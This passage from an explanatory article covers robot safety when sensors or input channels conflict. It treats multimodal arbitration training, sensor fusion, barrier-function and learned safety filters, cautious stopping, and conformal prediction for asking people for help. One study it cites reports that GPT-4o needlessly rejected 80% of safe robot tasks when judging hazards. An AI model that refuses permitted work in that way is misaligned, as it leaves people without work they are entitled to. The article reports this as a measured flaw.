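| No extra training | 42.8% | 56.6% | 0.6% |
| All four combinations | 61.3% | 30.5% | 8.2% |
| Swaps in one direction only | 45.1% | 36.9% | 18.0% |
| One input missing | 43.8% | 41.6% | 14.6% |
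| Swapped clips labelled as mismatches | 33.6% | 29.9% | 36.5% |

Training with missing inputs barely increased how often the model followed the sound, while training on all four combinations increased it by 18.5 percentage points. The extra unusable answers were mostly formatting errors. Excluding those answers, the model followed the sound 67% of the time, compared with 43% before training. The gain is real, but the model still wrongly followed the picture in almost a third of conflicts.

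The last row may be the most useful result for a robot near a safety limit, although the paper treats it as a failure because the sound alone was enough to answer the question. The model in that row explicitly reported a mismatch in about a third of its answers about conflicting inputs, which shows that training can make a model flag a conflict. Whether this would help a robot depends on how often the model also reports mismatches when the inputs are consistent.

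The method's main limitation is that the question has to specify which channel to trust, as "Is there a cello sound?" does. For questions that depended on both picture and sound, the researchers left the swapped clips out of training because they had no known correct answer. "How far away is the obstacle?" doesn't specify a channel either, so when a robot's camera and range sensor disagree, the correct answer is unknown unless an engineer has measured the true distance for each training example.

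### Corrections at run time

Once a model is trained, an engineer can adjust its arbitration heads to make it follow a chosen channel, or use a defensive prompt to make it look for conflicts, but neither method determines which channel is right. In *A Causality-aware Infer-diagnose-refine Framework*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) try to adjust the balance between channels automatically. Their software runs the policy three times at each step: once normally, once with blank images and once with the robot's state blanked. The difference between the normal action and the action with blank images measures how much vision influences the robot. If that influence is below a threshold, the software adds 8% of the difference to the action, along with a small correction based on the robot's state.

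For example, if a policy would drive at 0.50 m/s with the image and 0.40 m/s without it, the visual part of the correction raises the speed to 0.508 m/s. Such small changes increased success by 0.5 to 1.4 percentage points for four policies on LIBERO, where they already succeeded at least 95% of the time. On a real two-armed robot, average success rose from 56.5% to 75.3%. The robot also finished its successful trials in 41.5 seconds instead of 53.6, despite the extra computation.

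But an input that has more influence on the policy isn't necessarily accurate, and Zhang and colleagues didn't test camera faults or conflicting sensors. An image from a fogged lens may affect the policy little more than a blank one. The software would treat this as too little use of vision and push the robot further towards whatever the image suggests. Before the robot started, the researchers chose to strengthen the influence of vision. When they strengthened the influence of the robot's state readings instead, the success rate of one policy, X-VLA, fell from 96% to 77%.

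Software can also compare sensor reports before a language model receives them. The driving system in *Information Coordination as a Bridge* first converts lidar and radar detections to shared coordinates and matches those that seem to belong to the same object. It projects each object into the camera image to find the matching camera detection. For each property, such as position or type, it weights the sources by their past reliability, current confidence and agreement with the estimate so far. It uses covariance intersection when the sources share data, and marks a property as ambiguous if a reading fails a consistency check or no object type gets enough support.

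This system resolved 91.7% of conflicts and produced 0.1 invented objects per scene. Four pipelines that gave a language model the unreconciled reports resolved 2 to 4% and invented 0.9 to 1.6 objects per scene. Three of the four were the researchers' own reconstructions of published designs, so the originals might do better, but the gap is too large to dismiss. It also makes sense, because matching objects by position is a geometry problem that language models aren't built for.

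This count covers only conflicts about properties such as type or heading, for objects that at least two sources detected, so it excludes cases where the lidar detects an obstacle that the camera misses. The share of real objects kept matters more for a safety limit. The system's final list contained 89.2% of the real objects, while simply pooling all detections kept 92.5%. The system missed 44% more objects than pooling did, but it also produced fewer duplicates and false detections. A car could use the reconciled list for planning and the pooled detections for emergency braking.

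The weighting can also suppress a correct sensor. A reading two standard deviations from the current estimate loses more than 98% of its weight, and repeated disagreement lowers the sensor's reliability score for later frames. Two sources with the same fault can outweigh a third that is right, as the frozen sensors did on the A321. Using a language model also adds delay. In one test, language models answered questions 20 to 25 percentage points more accurately with the reconciled list, but took 2.5 to 4.5 seconds per answer. A car at 50 km/h travels about 35 to 60 m in that time, so emergency braking decisions can't wait for the language model.

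### Safety filters

A safety filter works outside the policy and does not require an explanation of why the policy chose an action. Many filters use a control barrier function h, whose value is zero or positive as long as the robot can stay within its limit. The filter allows h to fall, but more slowly as h nears zero.

Suppose the mobile robot approaches an obstacle at speed v, can brake at b, and has a clearance d. It needs v²/2b to stop, so the room it has left before it must brake fully is

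h = d − 1.0 − v²/2b

If u is the robot's acceleration, d changes at a rate of −v and v at a rate of u, so h changes at a rate of −v − vu/b. The filter requires this rate to be at least −αh, where α is a constant that the engineer chooses. Rearranging gives

u ≤ b(αh/v − 1)

When h reaches zero, the largest permitted acceleration is −b, which is full braking. The filter selects the permitted acceleration closest to the policy's output, so it changes nothing when that output is already safe. A larger α lets the robot keep its speed for longer and then brake harder.

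The guarantee applies to the clearance that the filter receives. Suppose the robot is moving at 1.0 m/s with a true clearance of 1.6 m, b is 1.0 m/s² and α is 1 per second. The table shows how the permitted acceleration depends on the estimate:

| Estimated clearance | h | Largest permitted acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6 m (correct) | 0.1 m | −0.9 m/s² |
| 2.5 m | 1.0 m | 0 |
| 3.0 m | 1.5 m | +0.5 m/s² |

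With the correct estimate, the robot has to brake hard. If the camera software reports 3.0 m, the filter lets the robot speed up. If the error stays at 1.4 m, the robot can reach the obstacle while the filter still calculates a clearance of 1.4 m and every step satisfies the condition.

A filter that uses the same camera as the policy can catch the policy's mistakes when the image is good. But if a camera fault hides the obstacle in 1 in 1,000 approaches, the filter fails in those same approaches and barely reduces the risk from that fault. If the filter instead uses a range sensor that independently misses 1% of obstacles, the camera and the sensor both fail in only 1 in 100,000 approaches, not counting common-cause failures.

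*VLSA* applies a barrier function to a robot arm. The software encloses the robot's hand and the obstacle in ellipsoids and uses the distance between them as h. In 1,600 simulated attempts with added obstacles, the share without a collision rose from 17.1% to 68.9%, or from 18.7% to 77.9% when the hand could move but not rotate. Average task success with the full range of movement also rose, from 57.8% to 67.5%, partly because the robot knocked objects over less often. The filter's calculation took 0.36 milliseconds per step.

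The paper proves that the hand can't collide with the obstacle if the software identifies the obstacle correctly and the ellipsoids fully enclose both. With the full range of movement, the robot still collided in 31% of attempts. The researchers attribute this mainly to perception errors, including misidentified obstacles and processing that made obstacles look smaller than they were. To remove stray measurements, for example, the software discards the 20% of depth points farthest from the obstacle's centre, some of which may belong to the obstacle. The filter also protects only the hand, so other parts of the arm can hit something. On the longest tasks, success with the full range of movement fell from 54.3% to 46.3%, possibly because avoiding an obstacle moves the arm into positions that were rare in the policy's training.

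Barrier functions like these need a limit that an engineer can express as a distance. Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026), in *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*, train a filter that accepts a limit in words, such as not disturbing a particular object. It uses Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, which calculates the smallest safety margin the robot would have if it did everything it could to stay safe from now on. In the braking example, a robot at 1.0 m/s and 1.6 m would brake fully and stop at 1.1 m, leaving a margin of 0.1 m. For limits that nobody can easily write as a formula, a neural network learns to estimate this margin. If the estimate for the policy's action is too low, the filter samples other actions and, from those it estimates to be safe, picks the one closest to the policy's action.

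In simulated tasks such as stacking blocks and wiping a table, Tabbara and colleagues found fewer violations and partial transfer to limits that weren't in training. However, a learned estimate doesn't provide the strict guarantee of a barrier function with a known distance. The version that uses camera images also processes them with π0.5's encoder, so if that encoder doesn't capture a thin chain, a π0.5 policy and its filter would both miss it, even with a perfect camera.

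Other filters build the limit from a VLM's judgement. In *Grounding Object-to-Object Hazard Reasoning into 3D Risk Fields for Task-Conditioned Safety* (Sosa Guzmán, Song and colleagues, 2026), the model either rejects a task or identifies hazards, such as carrying coffee over a laptop. The software then marks the space above the laptop as a region to avoid. Making GPT-4o choose from a fixed set of safety functions cut its missed hazards from 25% to 7.5% and its needless rejections from 80% to zero. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, the same change raised missed hazards from 0.7% to 23.6%, so engineers have to test each model separately. A single camera records the scene only once, before the robot moves, so the filter won't account for a laptop that someone puts down afterwards.

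### Acting when the conflict remains

When a robot detects a conflict but can't tell which sensor is wrong, it can act on the most cautious plausible reading. If the range sensor reads 0.8 m and the camera 3.0 m, the robot uses 0.8 m and stops. The reading must be plausible because a robot that stopped for every alarm could stay in front of a mirror indefinitely. An engineer might let the robot disregard a sensor that has failed a separate self-test, but not one that merely differs from the majority.

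The cautious reading is harder to choose when there are limits on both sides. A car that swerves to avoid a possible obstacle on its left may get too close to a cyclist on its right. The agent driving the car needs to compare possible actions across all plausible readings, instead of taking the worst reading for one limit and ignoring the other.

Slowing down gives the robot time to collect more evidence. At 1.0 m/s, a robot that can brake at 1.0 m/s² needs 0.5 m to stop. If its clearance is 1.6 m and must not fall below 1.0 m, it has only 0.1 seconds before it must brake fully. At 0.5 m/s, it needs 0.125 m to stop and has 0.95 seconds. With a sensor that takes ten readings a second, that is enough time for nine readings instead of one.

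More readings help only if they contain new information, because averaging can't remove an error they all share. Moving the camera sideways or switching on a light may therefore help more than waiting. The robot also needs a deadline for deciding what to do. The Waymo car that slowed at flood water and then drove into it shows what can happen if slowing down doesn't lead to a decision.

If the evidence is still unclear at the deadline, a warehouse robot should usually stop. But stopping can be dangerous. A car that stops in a fast lane may be hit from behind, and a two-legged robot that freezes mid-step may fall. An aircraft can't stop, so its crew needs a way to keep flying safely without the disputed sensors.

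The stopping rule can take this into account if the harm assigned to stopping varies with the situation. If stopping in traffic is a tenth as bad as a collision, instead of a hundredth, the threshold rises from 1% to 10%. A 5% chance of an obstacle would then justify stopping in a warehouse but not in traffic. The car could instead slow gradually and pull over, which is less harmful than an abrupt stop and still lowers the speed of any impact. Engineers have to plan this manoeuvre in advance and make sure it doesn't depend on the sensor in dispute.

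### Deciding when to ask

A robot can also ask a person, if that person can answer in time and has information the sensors lack. The worker who said the aisle was clear may repeat the mistake unless they look again. At 1.0 m/s the robot would travel 10 m while waiting 10 seconds for an answer, so it normally has to stop before asking. If the robot asks too often, people start answering without checking.

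Conformal prediction is a statistical method for setting the threshold that determines when a robot asks for help. Suppose the robot's model gives probabilities for "clear" and "blocked". An engineer collects 199 scenes with known answers and records the probability the model gave to the right answer in each. The threshold is the second-lowest of these probabilities, say 3%. In a new scene, the robot keeps every answer with a probability of at least 3% and asks for help if it keeps both.

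The guarantee can be shown by ranking all 200 scenes by the probability the model gives the right answer. If the new scene comes from the same source as the other 199, it is equally likely to take any place in the ranking. The robot discards the right answer only if the new scene is one of the two lowest, which happens at most 2 times in 200, or 1%. This holds even if the model's probabilities are inaccurate, but with a poor model the threshold will be lower and the robot will ask more often.

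The same procedure can set the margin for a safety filter. An engineer would measure how much the camera overstated the clearance in 199 approaches and subtract the second-largest error from each new estimate. In at least 99% of similar approaches, the true clearance would then be no smaller than the distance the filter uses.

A conflict can break the assumption that the new scene resembles the old ones. If the engineer collected all 199 scenes with clean, working cameras, the guarantee doesn't cover a robot with a dirty lens or a camera under attack. Even when the assumption holds, the 99% is an average over all scenes. If one scene in 100 contains a conflict, the robot could be wrong in every conflict and still meet the guarantee.

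The method also depends on the model's final probabilities, which can hide a disagreement between sources. If a worker's message outweighs an image of an obstacle, the robot may keep "clear" as its only answer and drive on without asking, unless its software also compares the message and the image separately.

An engineer can use a consistency gate to identify conflict scenes and set a separate threshold for them. A 1% error rate requires at least 99 conflict scenes with known answers, and these scenes must resemble the conflicts the robot will encounter. With fewer scenes, the method can meet its guarantee only by keeping both answers, so the robot asks about every conflict, which is a sensible default for a fault that the engineers have rarely seen.
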